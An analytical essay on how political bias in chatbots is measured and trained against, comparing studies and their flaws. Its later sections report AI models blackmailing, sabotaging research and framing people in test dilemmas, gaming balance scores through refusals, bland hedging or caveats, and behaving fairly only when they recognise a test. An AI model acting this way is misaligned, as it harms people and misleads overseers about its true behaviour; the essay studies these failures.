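Human disagreement limits what any score can show. Church and Hestness describe this limit in part-of-speech tagging, which means labeling each word as a noun, verb and so on. Human judges agree with one another about as often as computer systems agree with the judges. Once a system reaches that level, a higher score may reflect better tagging or just a closer imitation of whoever wrote the answer key.

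But equal agreement doesn't make the system as good as a person. Church and Hestness call it a difference of opinion when two people label a word differently, but a computer also makes mistakes that no person would. Automatic scoring counts both as errors, and Church and Hestness think this confusion held tagging research back for decades. They propose sending the cases where a system differs from the answer key to human judges, who can recognize a reasonable alternative.

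Some disagreement about political answers comes from oversights, such as when one of Anthropic's human graders misses a weak argument that another notices. Translation also involves preferences, since one reader may want a literal version and another a natural one. In both tasks, more careful judges and clearer instructions would remove part of the disagreement.

The analogy fails when disagreement follows people's values. If judges of a translation make unrelated mistakes, averaging more of their ratings brings the result closer to a judgment they share. But suppose supporters of a policy rate an answer 0.8 on average and opponents rate it 0.4. An evenly split panel will average about 0.6, and one with three supporters for every opponent about 0.7. Recruiting ten times as many people makes each average more precise but doesn't bring the two closer together, because the difference comes from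 who is on the panel.

BLEU's way of handling several right answers also fails for contested values. A translation succeeds if it closely matches any one reference. But if liberals and conservatives each wrote reference answers about abortion, a model could match the liberal ones perfectly and be completely one-sided. The scoring rule would have to require answers acceptable to both groups, so Stray and colleagues use approval from both sides as a substitute for an answer key.

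Sending disputed cases to human judges has the same difficulty, since the two sides may disagree again over whether an answer was biased. Developers can still check an automatic score against human ratings, as BLEU's inventors did, as long as they keep the sides separate. They would ask people on each side to rate a range of answers, then compare the score with each group's ratings. If the score tracked liberals' ratings closely and conservatives' hardly at all, the test would be using liberals' judgments as its answer key.

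## Do different tests of political balance agree with each other?

A developer without an accepted answer key can still check whether different tests of political balance agree. Independent measures of the same property have convergent validity when they give similar results. If a spring scale and a balance scale both put a suitcase at 20 kilograms, that is probably its weight, because a worn spring and a worn pivot would rarely produce the same wrong number. But two spring scales from the same faulty batch could easily give the same wrong weight.

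Tests of political balance are independent to the extent that they use different questions, answer formats and graders. Two tests may give the same models different scores because one is stricter, but they should rank those models in roughly the same order. This comparison requires both tests to cover the same models. If one test scores GPT-5 and the other scores GPT-5.5, a difference in the results may come from the models rather than the tests.

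### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026, the Washington Post published a test of six models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The questions, on subjects such as the death penalty, the electoral college and taxes on the wealthy, came from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which Americans judged which way answers leaned. The Post told each model to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, without using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. A reporter then marked the phrases that supported a left-leaning or right-leaning position and noted whether each answer contained one kind or both.

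The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of each model's answers that gave only left-leaning arguments: 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which the social media company Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93%.

With 30 questions, each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points, so Claude and Grok were one answer apart, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini were 22 answers apart. The Post also asked every model each question five times, had a language model classify the results, and found the shares fairly stable, so the large gaps were not an accident of one run.

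The companies objected to the test conditions. Anthropic said Claude normally has more room for context, OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini.

The Post's ranking resembles that of the earlier survey, whose respondents also rated Google's models the least slanted and OpenAI's the most. But this is weak evidence of convergent validity. The Post reused the survey's questions and, except for the length limit, its instructions, so any fault in them would affect both results. The two studies also tested different generations of models.

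### The same test without the word limit

A critic of the Post's method reran the experiment on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, changing one condition at a time. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the answers. It had matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, so a difference in scoring can't explain much of the results. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
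|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions dropped as well | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit leaves less room for a second side. The effect of the other instructions is harder to explain. When the critic removed them one by one, the instruction not to title the essay seemed to matter more than the one setting the reading level, although the difference was within the margin of error. The likely reason is that the word "essay" suggests an argument for something.

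In the last step, the critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This removed a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would say no, so a model that argues only against conquest isn't really siding with Democrats. But Gemini looked more balanced under the Post's scoring because it gave an argument in favor.

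Much of GPT-5.5's remaining one-sidedness was on the questions that this filter removed. The percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model before the filter, and 95 remained after it. If the 150 figure is right, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to about 36 of the 55 removed questions (65%) but only 15 of the other 95 (16%). Whether GPT-5.5 counts as biased therefore depends heavily on which questions belong in the test.

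The 30-word limit did not force any model to take sides, since Gemini fitted both positions into it. The Post's test therefore detected a real difference in what models leave out when they are short of space. That difference matters to someone who wants a one-line answer, but it doesn't show how models handle an ordinary conversation about politics.

### The same answers under a stricter rule

An answer can mention both sides and still favor one. The critic had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 rescore each model's 95 answers for any preference, including cases where the right-leaning argument got only a token mention. By this rule, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's favored the left. Right-leaning arguments got no real consideration in 21.1% of GPT-5.5's answers, but got at least some in all of Claude's.

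Some questions had loaded wording, which can make this rule misleading. One asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", and a conservative could easily support academic freedom. A third scoring rule was therefore based on an answer's overall lean, including its evidence, framing and conclusion. Under this rule, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of center, but only 10.5% were solidly on the left. For Claude, 15.8% were left of center and none were solidly on the left.

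Depending on the rule, 15.8%, 72.6% or 67.4% of the same 95 GPT-5.5 answers counted as left-leaning. Claude scored as the more balanced of the two models under every rule, so the order was much more consistent than the percentages. But two models are too few to establish a ranking, and nobody reran the other four.

### Political compass quizzes

The Political Compass Test is older and simpler. Respondents strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree with each of 62 statements, such as that it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth. Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Maxim Lott runs a website, Tracking AI, that quizzes chatbots every day.

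These quizzes are cheap to run and need no grader, but forcing a model to pick an option is a serious flaw, because users mostly see what it writes when it doesn't have to pick one. Willison's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* recounts a 2023 dispute over a study that used the compass's four options. When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked open-ended questions instead, the models were far more likely to give unbiased answers.

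The scores are also unstable. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that a model's position could change significantly after rephrasing the prompt or fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of texts). Fine-tuning on politically neutral texts, such as mathematical formulas, shifted the scores no differently from fine-tuning on political ones. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports similar instability in eight open-weight models across 14 languages, and points out that the economic axis rests on only 18 questions, so a few changed answers can move a model a long way.

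Different questionnaires do agree in placing models left of center. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports this result for six models on the compass, a typology quiz from the Pew Research Center and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. This agreement is weaker evidence of convergent validity than it appears, because the models' answers changed with who was asking. On 500 of the most partisan survey questions, their answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70% to 77% of the time. After a one-sentence introduction from a "conservative Republican", the range fell to between 14% and 43%. An introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%.

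Törnberg and Schimmel think that models treat a bare multiple-choice question as coming from a researcher who expects a liberal answer. When they asked models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time, even though the questioner had not been described. A model's account of its own behavior is unreliable evidence of what causes it, but the reversal itself shows that three questionnaires can agree because their shared format biases them in the same way.

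### A questionnaire and real referendums

Switzerland allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can give the same models two kinds of political question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) used Smartvote, an online questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and 48 federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026. For each referendum, the models read a summary from the official voter booklet and had to answer yes or no. Barmettler compared the Smartvote answers with those of 184 members of parliament, and the referendum answers with the parties' voting recommendations.

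Eight leading models completed both Smartvote and the referendum test. On Smartvote, the models tended to agree most with the left-wing parties and less with each party further to the right. The average rank correlation between a party's position and a model's agreement with it was −0.77, where −1 would mean that agreement fell at every step to the right. On the referendums, the average correlation was +0.34, and five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict its position on the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

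Barmettler attributes the change to the difference between abstract principles and concrete decisions. That may be right, but the tests also differed in other ways. Smartvote offered four answers and included arguments for and against, while the main referendum test offered only yes or no and included only a summary.

A party-agreement score can also reflect habits that aren't political. Grok 4.20 answered yes to only three of the 48 proposals. It rejected 91% of those where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one, so its answers opposed change in either political direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the Post's test, was left out of the comparison because it refused to answer 98% of the time, which could be read as either perfect neutrality or a missing result.

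### The language of the request

Most tests of balance are in English, so a developer could pass them with a model that takes sides in other languages. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, had four models write about 60 issues concerning the United States and China, in English and Chinese. On the Chinese issues, DeepSeek-V3 wrote exclusively favorable texts 10.9% of the time in English and 30.2% in Chinese. For the American model Llama 3.3, the rate rose from 7.0% to 16.7%. Overall, the models' stances differed slightly more between languages than between American and Chinese models.

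Amayuelas and colleagues, whose comparison of graders appeared earlier, also measured balance without a grader. For every combination of model, language and topic, they had the model write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish that model's own arguments for and against, then used it to place the neutral passages on a line between the two. Each model is compared with itself, so the method doesn't require deciding which side is left-wing.

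Of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, 62% involved the language, 26% the topic and 12% the model. No language's passages were consistently closer to the conservative or liberal side. For example, a model's neutral text in Thai might be closer than its English text to the case for one policy but further from the case for another. The researchers used only one set of translated phrases, so they can't fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of those particular translations.

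The patterned part was also only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% was variation among the ten neutral passages within each combination. It stayed as large when the researchers removed almost all randomness from the models' output, so it came mainly from the wording of the requests. Language accounted for roughly 7% of the total, and the choice of model for 1% to 2%. A developer who tests only one wording per topic therefore learns little about how two similar models compare, however often they rerun the test.

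### Pressure over a long role-play

A single request may also miss positions that a model takes only under pressure. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-plays on subjects such as a sanctuary city or a higher minimum wage. In the four stages of each role-play, the model reacted to a conflict, weighed competing loyalties, said what it would not compromise on before a deadline, and finally said what it had sacrificed.

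The models committed themselves more firmly in the role-plays, averaging 4.47 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.08 for a direct political question. Their political lean shifted by an average of only 0.61 points between the first and last stages, on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). This suggests that pressure makes a model's lean easier to see without creating a new one. But the lean could also belong to the character the model was playing, as Khetan and Khetan acknowledge.

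The scale itself is a bigger problem. Three graders rated each response on ten traits, five of which counted as left-wing and five as right-wing. "Nuanced pragmatism", defined as balancing competing values, counted as left-wing, and "moral certainty" as right-wing. Suppose a response gets full marks for nuance, none for certainty and a middling 10 out of 20 on everything else. Its score is:

(10 × 0.875) + (−10 × −1.0) = 18.75

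The tens are the ratings converted to a scale from −10 to 10, and the other numbers are the traits' weights. A response can therefore score almost 19 points to the left just for weighing both sides. Khetan and Khetan wrote a balanced answer as a check, and the graders gave it an average score of +15.5, also to the left.

Which model looks most balanced depends on whether the standard is zero or the balanced answer's score of +15.5. In one of the paper's tables, Grok 4.1 scores −7.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores +24.8, so Grok is closer to zero but Claude is closer to +15.5. A second table gives different overall scores, with Grok at −17.8, Claude at +27.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at +14.2, which makes Gemini the most balanced by either standard. The paper does not explain why the tables differ. The safest conclusion is that Grok is well to the right of the other models, since both tables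 show this.

### 148,000 texts on Swedish politics

Before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing tasks that voters might give them, such as a speech, a letter or a social media caption. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks and three framings (neutral, favorable and unfavorable), which made 148,302 requests in Swedish across the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text on a five-step scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it, or marked it as a refusal. The researchers had not yet finished checking these classifications against human ones.

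When the framing was neutral, the version of GPT then behind ChatGPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 for Mistral Large, 11 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 9 for Grok 4.3. The Post had found an OpenAI model the most one-sided of six, but that model was GPT-5.5, and the Swedish researchers used a "latest" version that could change, so the two results do not show that one model behaved in opposite ways.

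The "neutral" framing may also be misnamed. The study's English example of a neutral request asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", so a model that follows the instruction will argue for adoption. This would help explain why no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals under this framing. GPT's high score may therefore partly reflect a reluctance to write the requested argument, which Forum AI's experts would count as a failure of neutrality.

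Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) emphasized parties when announcing the results. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, a center-left party, but no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin. Parties' positions ran from −2 to +2 with no zero, so a model that was neutral on everything would be closest to whichever party most often chose the milder answers, whether that party was on the left or the right.

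An average near the middle can also hide one-sided texts. When asked to write about introducing a third legal gender, Grok produced 11 texts entirely in favor, 20 entirely against and 43 in between, so a user who asked for a single text could have received one from any of these groups. Grok's average was −0.46, mildly opposed, while the other models averaged +0.83.

### Comparing the tests

The table lists the main tests and the model that came closest to balance on each. Most of the tests did not include the models that came closest on the others.

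| Test | Task for the model | Scoring | Most balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul, Washington Post | Answer 30 questions in 30 words | Left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Rerun of the Post's test | Answer 19 or so of the questions at any length | The same, then two stricter rules | Claude Opus 4.8, of two models |
| Political compass, run by Törnberg and Schimmel | Agree or disagree with 62 statements | Average position from left to right | Llama 4 Maverick |
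| Barmettler | Answer yes or no to 48 referendums | Agreement with party recommendations | No ranking |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | Write neutral passages in 16 languages | Position between the model's own opposing arguments | Gemini 3 Flash, the steadiest across languages |
| Khetan and Khetan | Play a role through four stages | Ten weighted political traits | Grok 4.1 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, depending on the table |
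| Bruinsma and colleagues | Complete 77 writing tasks on 107 proposals | Proposals with mostly neutral texts | GPT, "latest" version |
| Anthropic, Paired Prompts | Help with matched requests from opposing sides | Equally helpful answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Google's models appear three or four times, but they are different models. At most, this suggests that Google has consistently trained its models to be cautious about politics.

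Chance explains small gaps like the one answer that separated Claude from Grok in the Post's test, since the wording of a request can easily make a bigger difference. It can't explain why GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from 80% to 34% without the added instructions, or why six models reversed their apparent politics for a conservative user.

Faulty design explains more of the disagreement between tests. PoliticsBench counts nuance as left-wing, and the Post treated opposition to military conquest as a partisan position. Researchers could correct these faults without settling what balance means.

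Even without these faults, the tests would not all agree, because they measure different properties under one name. The clearest case is Llama 4 Maverick. On the political compass, it was the closest to the center of six models, at −0.42 on a scale from −2 to 2, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both below −1. In Anthropic's Paired Prompts test, those two models scored 89% and 94% for even-handedness, and Llama scored 66%. The system prompts differed, so the comparison is imperfect. But the results are compatible, because a model can pick moderate answers on a quiz and still write a better essay for one side than for the other, or pick left-wing answers whenever it has to choose and still help both sides equally well.

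The tests agree more on narrower questions. The Post's test and the Swedish one both included Grok 4.3, though they used different questions, languages, formats and graders. According to The Decoder, Grok gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on transgender rights in the Post's test, and in the Swedish test it was the outlier in opposing a third legal gender. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other model in both tests, gave mostly one-sided answers in the Post's test and rarely wrote neutral texts in the Swedish one. PARETO, which used a different method, also supports the general finding that most models lean left on American issues, because its liberal participants favored most models' default answers more than its conservative participants did.

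These results are a reason to report a model's behavior by topic and type of request rather than give it a single score for balance. An engineer can act on the finding that Grok 4.3 writes one-sidedly about gender, and a researcher can check it with a different test. To produce a single score, a developer has to decide how much weight to give a forced choice on a quiz relative to an unequal pair of essays, and that decision could determine which model ranks first.

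## Does training against the score produce the behavior?

OpenAI and Anthropic want engineers to use balance scores to improve their models. That works only if raising the score also makes the answers fairer. Goodhart's law implies that optimizing for the score can raise it without making the answers fairer, and this can happen in at least four ways. A developer may choose a model that scored well by luck. Training may push a model past the point where higher scores go with fairer answers. A model may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses, or to be fair only when a prompt looks like the test. These problems need different remedies, since a longer test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't fix a faulty grader.

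### Choosing a lucky model

Suppose that each model's score is the sum of its true balance and an error:

score = true balance + error

The error depends on things like which prompts are in the test and how the grader reads a borderline answer. Assume that it is independent of true balance and that both follow a bell curve. For a model that scores d points above average:

expected true advantage = d × variance of true balance / (variance of true balance + variance of error)

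If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 1/2. A model that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true advantage of 1 point, with the other point due to luck. Its expected score on a fresh test of the same kind is 1 point above average.

The more versions a developer chooses among, the more luck adds to the best score. If true balance and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring of 20 versions will be about 2.6 points above the mean, on average, and about 1.3 of those points will reflect better balance. But if all 20 versions are equally balanced, the whole improvement will be luck.

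Companies have chosen models this way on Chatbot Arena without telling the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. It also estimated that training on data from the site could improve a model's result on a related test by up to 112%. A model that improves after such training may have become better at pleasing the site's visitors in general, or only more familiar with the questions they tend to ask.

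It's even easier to hide repeated attempts on a test with public prompts, because developers can run it in-house as often as they like. A reader who sees a score of 97% can't tell whether it came from the only run or the best of 50. Developers can fix this by scoring the chosen model once more, on prompts that weren't used to choose it, and publishing that result.

Luck in the choice of prompts matters less on a large test. For a model that passes 95% of 1,350 pairs, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points if the pairs are independent. Chance could therefore explain a one-point difference between two models, but not a ten-point one.

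### Pushing past the useful range

A score can correlate with fairness among ordinary models but not among models trained to raise it. Adding a counterargument to an essay that has none may well make it fairer, so a count of counterarguments might rank today's models sensibly. But a model trained to maximize that count would write essays that no longer argue for anything. Testing on more prompts would not fix this, because it would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

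Results from Phan and colleagues suggest that the model with the highest score for even-handedness might not be very helpful. One of the two scores in their test, Sentiment Consistency, rates how evenly a model treats parallel subjects on the left and right. Of about 25 released models, Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had the highest Sentiment Consistency, at 48.6%, and the lowest score for helpfulness, at 24.4%. A developer who chose a model by Sentiment Consistency alone would therefore have picked the least helpful one. This isn't an example of Goodhart's law, because nobody had trained Claude 3 Opus on this measure.

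### Passing matched prompts without being fair

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test compares the help a model gives to each side, so a habit that affects both answers equally may not lower the even-handedness score. The table shows four such habits and whether two other scores would detect them.

| Habit | Even-handedness | Separate refusal score | Separate quality score for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
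| Refusing both requests | Pass | Catches it | Catches it |
| Writing two equally bland answers | Pass | Misses it | Catches it |
| Adding the same stock caveats to both | Pass | Usually misses it | Catches it if the grader marks down needless caveats |
| Writing two equally misleading essays | Pass | Misses it | Catches it if the grader checks the facts |

Anthropic reports refusals separately, so readers can see how often a model refuses. Adding stock caveats raises a model's score on Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives, so that measure would not expose them. Blandness is the hardest of these habits to notice in the published results, because two dull answers can easily tie.

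Phan and colleagues point out that a model can also game a helpfulness score by adopting whatever slant the request invites, which would lead it to write partisan material for everyone who asked. They therefore require a model to do well on both helpfulness and Sentiment Consistency.

A test of Claude Opus 4.7 shows how a developer can trade helpfulness for Sentiment Consistency. Adding the political instructions from the system prompt of Anthropic's own chatbot raised Sentiment Consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowered helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed. Many answers went from fully helpful to partly helpful. Some of the test's requests were deliberately blunt, such as asking how bad something is and adding "Don't hold back!" Readers who think such requests call for some caution will see the drop in helpfulness as less of a loss.

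More scores don't help if the grader makes the same mistake on all of them. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, the grader seemed to count rebuttals as help. A model trained against that grader could learn to write rebuttals for the side it favored less and still get full reward. Scoring the finished model with a different grader would expose this, unless the new grader had the same weakness.

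### Claude's rise to 99%

In April 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic's October post on the midterm elections reported a score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The rise was probably gradual, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes it as only slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

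If the test still had 1,350 pairs, failures fell from about 68 for Opus 4.7 to about 14 for Opus 5.5. Luck in the choice of pairs would almost never produce a drop that large. But The Stochastic Parrot found no pair count, grader or margin of error for the October scores on the Anthropic pages it checked. A change of grader could explain the whole rise in the score, since Amayuelas and colleagues found that two graders could differ by 11 points on the same answers.

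Several other causes are possible. Anthropic may have improved its training for balance or its system prompt. The training text for newer models may also have included the public prompt pairs or discussions of them. A more capable model may also write two good essays where an older one wrote a good essay and a mediocre one.

A score of 99% is still informative. On these requests, and in this grader's judgment, Claude now rarely gives one side noticeably better help.

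However, the test can no longer show much more progress. In 2025, two of Anthropic's graders disagreed on 8% of pairs, several times the 1% that now fail. They would probably disagree less often about a model with so few failures, but it's hard to know whether a rise from 99% to 99.5% would be due to the model or the grader.

Anthropic's test may have missed progress even before this. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% in November 2025, and Opus 4.7 scored the same five months later. On Phan and colleagues' test, Sentiment Consistency rose from 29.8% to 39.3% between those two models, and helpfulness rose from 59.0% to 64.3%. These percentages are averages on a three-point scale, so 39.3% is not the share of pairs that were free of bias. But they leave plenty of room for improvement in a model that scored near the top on Anthropic's test.

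Gains can also disappear in later releases. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less biased than its earlier models, and Phan and colleagues' results partly support this. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, Sentiment Consistency rose from 28.4% to 42.6% and helpfulness from 52.4% to 86.8%. For GPT-5.2, they fell to 35.4% and 50.8%, which put helpfulness below GPT-4o's level.

### How Political Consistency Training works

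Claude's scores can't show what training on a balance measure does, because too many things changed between models. Phan and colleagues ran a more controlled test of their method, Political Consistency Training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and compared the trained model with the original.

They began with Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which contains about a thousand topics. A language model kept the roughly 500 that divide left and right in American or Western politics. From these, the researchers made two sets of 500 training prompts:

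- **Helpfulness prompts** ask how good or bad a particular position, policy or person is. A grader scores each answer from 0, for a refusal or extreme hedging, to 5, for a direct and thoughtful response.
- **Sentiment prompts** say only "Tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The grader places the trained model's answer on a scale between them, and the midpoint earns the most.

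For the sentiment prompts, the reward is the points for balance multiplied by the points for helpfulness. The table shows some examples calculated from the published values.

| Answer | Balance points | Helpfulness points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but sitting on the fence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Heavily slanted but substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
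| Useless, with or without a slant | 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 |

The score multiplies points for balance by points for usefulness, so an evasive answer that is perfectly balanced but useless earns nothing. Adding the points would give that answer 4, the same as a heavily slanted but substantive one. Phan and colleagues report that training on either set of prompts alone teaches the model a shortcut. Training only on the sentiment prompts pushes it towards hedging and refusal, while training only on the helpfulness prompts makes it agree with whatever the prompt suggests.

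### What changed, on the researchers' test and on others

The researchers' own test contains 50 pairs of subjects and asks for praise or criticism of each in five wordings. Training raised Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best released model in the main comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% on consistency and 87.6% on helpfulness.

One of the test's wordings, "Tell me how good socialism is", is almost the same as the helpfulness prompts used in training. Sentiment Consistency rose by 40 points on that wording, 40 on requests to argue a position, 34 on requests for evidence and 33 on requests for a paragraph. If the model had learned only the training format, the gains on the other wordings should have been much smaller. It is less clear that the test's subjects were new to the model, because lists of controversial issues are likely to overlap.

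There is also some evidence that the model did not just learn to exploit its grader's weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the grader during training, and GPT-5.5 was the grader for the main results. If the model had learned to exploit weaknesses particular to Gemini, its gain should be unusually large under Gemini's grading. The gain in Sentiment Consistency was 39 points with Gemini as grader, compared with 41 with GPT-5.5, 37 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 25 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The smaller gain with DeepSeek suggests that part of the improvement depends on the grader. This comparison would not reveal a weakness shared by all four graders.

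Phan and colleagues also tested the model on Anthropic's Paired Prompts, which they had not trained it on and which are worded quite differently. Its even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%, above the 90% they measured for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Refusals fell from 4% to zero, so the gain did not come from refusing both sides. Answers also acknowledged opposing views slightly more often.

This result is the best evidence that training on a balance score can improve behavior beyond the training prompts, but it also gives reason to be cautious about the Paired Prompts test. A small model scored 98% on Paired Prompts after training on about 1,000 prompts, yet it still often treated the two sides differently on the researchers' own test. Either even-handedness is fairly easy to train, or Paired Prompts is fairly easy to pass, or both.

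Two other results concern behavior the researchers did not train directly. In one test, the model chose between outcomes affecting different numbers of people from different groups. From its choices, the researchers inferred how many lives in one group it treated as equal to one life in another. For racial groups, the typical ratio to the reference group fell from about 38 to about 3, where 1 would mean equal value. For political groups, it fell from about 28 to 5. These ratios come from forced choices, which can be unstable, but they moved in the direction expected from a general improvement in fairness.

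In the other test, the model chose between pairs of policy proposals. Its choices moved towards the center, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale that places Bernie Sanders at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7, based on a language model's simulations of the two politicians. A developer might welcome this shift, but it is a side effect of training meant to change how the model treats each side, not which policies it picks. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily where most people would agree. They suggest that developers might instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before making recommendations.

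The additional tests all concern politics or the value of different people's lives, so they would not show whether the model had become worse at mathematics or more willing to help with dangerous requests.

The method also depends on the slanted answers that define the two ends of the scale. If the left-wing answer is mild and the right-wing answer is extreme, the midpoint between them will lean right, and the model will learn to treat that lean as balance. The researchers tested candidate models for writing these answers and found GPT-5.5 unsuitable because 55% of its pairs were nearly indistinguishable. Almost all of Gemini's pairs were clearly different, but two answers can be clearly different without being equally far from a fair one. Phan and colleagues have not yet tried slanted answers written and labeled by people.

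### Training on the test and training on reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *Teaching Claude Why* when they trained on cases resembling a test. They studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude, working on its own, could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

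The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. They then rewrote the examples so that the AI also discussed its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

Training on test-like cases almost solved the problem as the test measured it, but did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained partly on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

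A different set of examples worked better. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked Claude for advice, and Claude explained what to do and why but took no action itself. Training on these examples matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehavior rate was 19%.

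Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, even though neither resembled the test. In one experiment, the two together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The constitution includes the principle of treating political viewpoints with equal depth and rigor, so similar material might improve political balance. But these experiments measured blackmail and sabotage, so the results may not carry over to politics.

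The two papers seem to disagree about whether training on test-like cases works, perhaps partly because one tested its models on cases much closer to the training data. Paired Prompts uses different wording from Phan and colleagues' training prompts, but it still consists of single requests about American politics. The audits in Kutasov and colleagues' study covered situations very different from the training data. Political Consistency Training might look less successful if the model had to choose sources for a news summary or advise a voter over a long conversation.

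Kutasov and colleagues also think direct training makes sense for a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. They object to it when the test represents a much broader failing. A developer who only wants equally good essays for both sides can reasonably train on pairs of essays. But if the developer wants a model that treats people fairly whatever their politics, the essays are only a sample of that behavior, and training on them may improve the essays without improving the rest of it.

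A low blackmail rate does not rule out other failures in AI agents. A year after the original blackmail experiments, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Developers can train on several tests and hold others back. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) models this mathematically, treating each test as a proxy with its own examples, scoring rule and acceptable level of error. The model is used to study how many proxies an AI must learn from before it does well on others in the same family. Any guarantee depends on assumptions about how the tests relate to one another and to the real aim. Those assumptions are hard to justify for political balance, because people disagree about which tests belong in the family.

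Improvements also have to last through later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and stories persisted through later reinforcement learning. In a separate project, where AI agents designed the alignment training, Anthropic did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive training on other tasks. Developers keep training models for coding and other skills, so a balance score measured partway through training may not apply to the model they release.

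### When a model recognizes the test

A post in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter suggests asking whether a model would score higher if it knew it was being tested. Knowing wouldn't help with a physics problem, which the model would still have to solve, but it could help a great deal on a test of values, because the model could give the fair answer when it detects a test and a different one otherwise.

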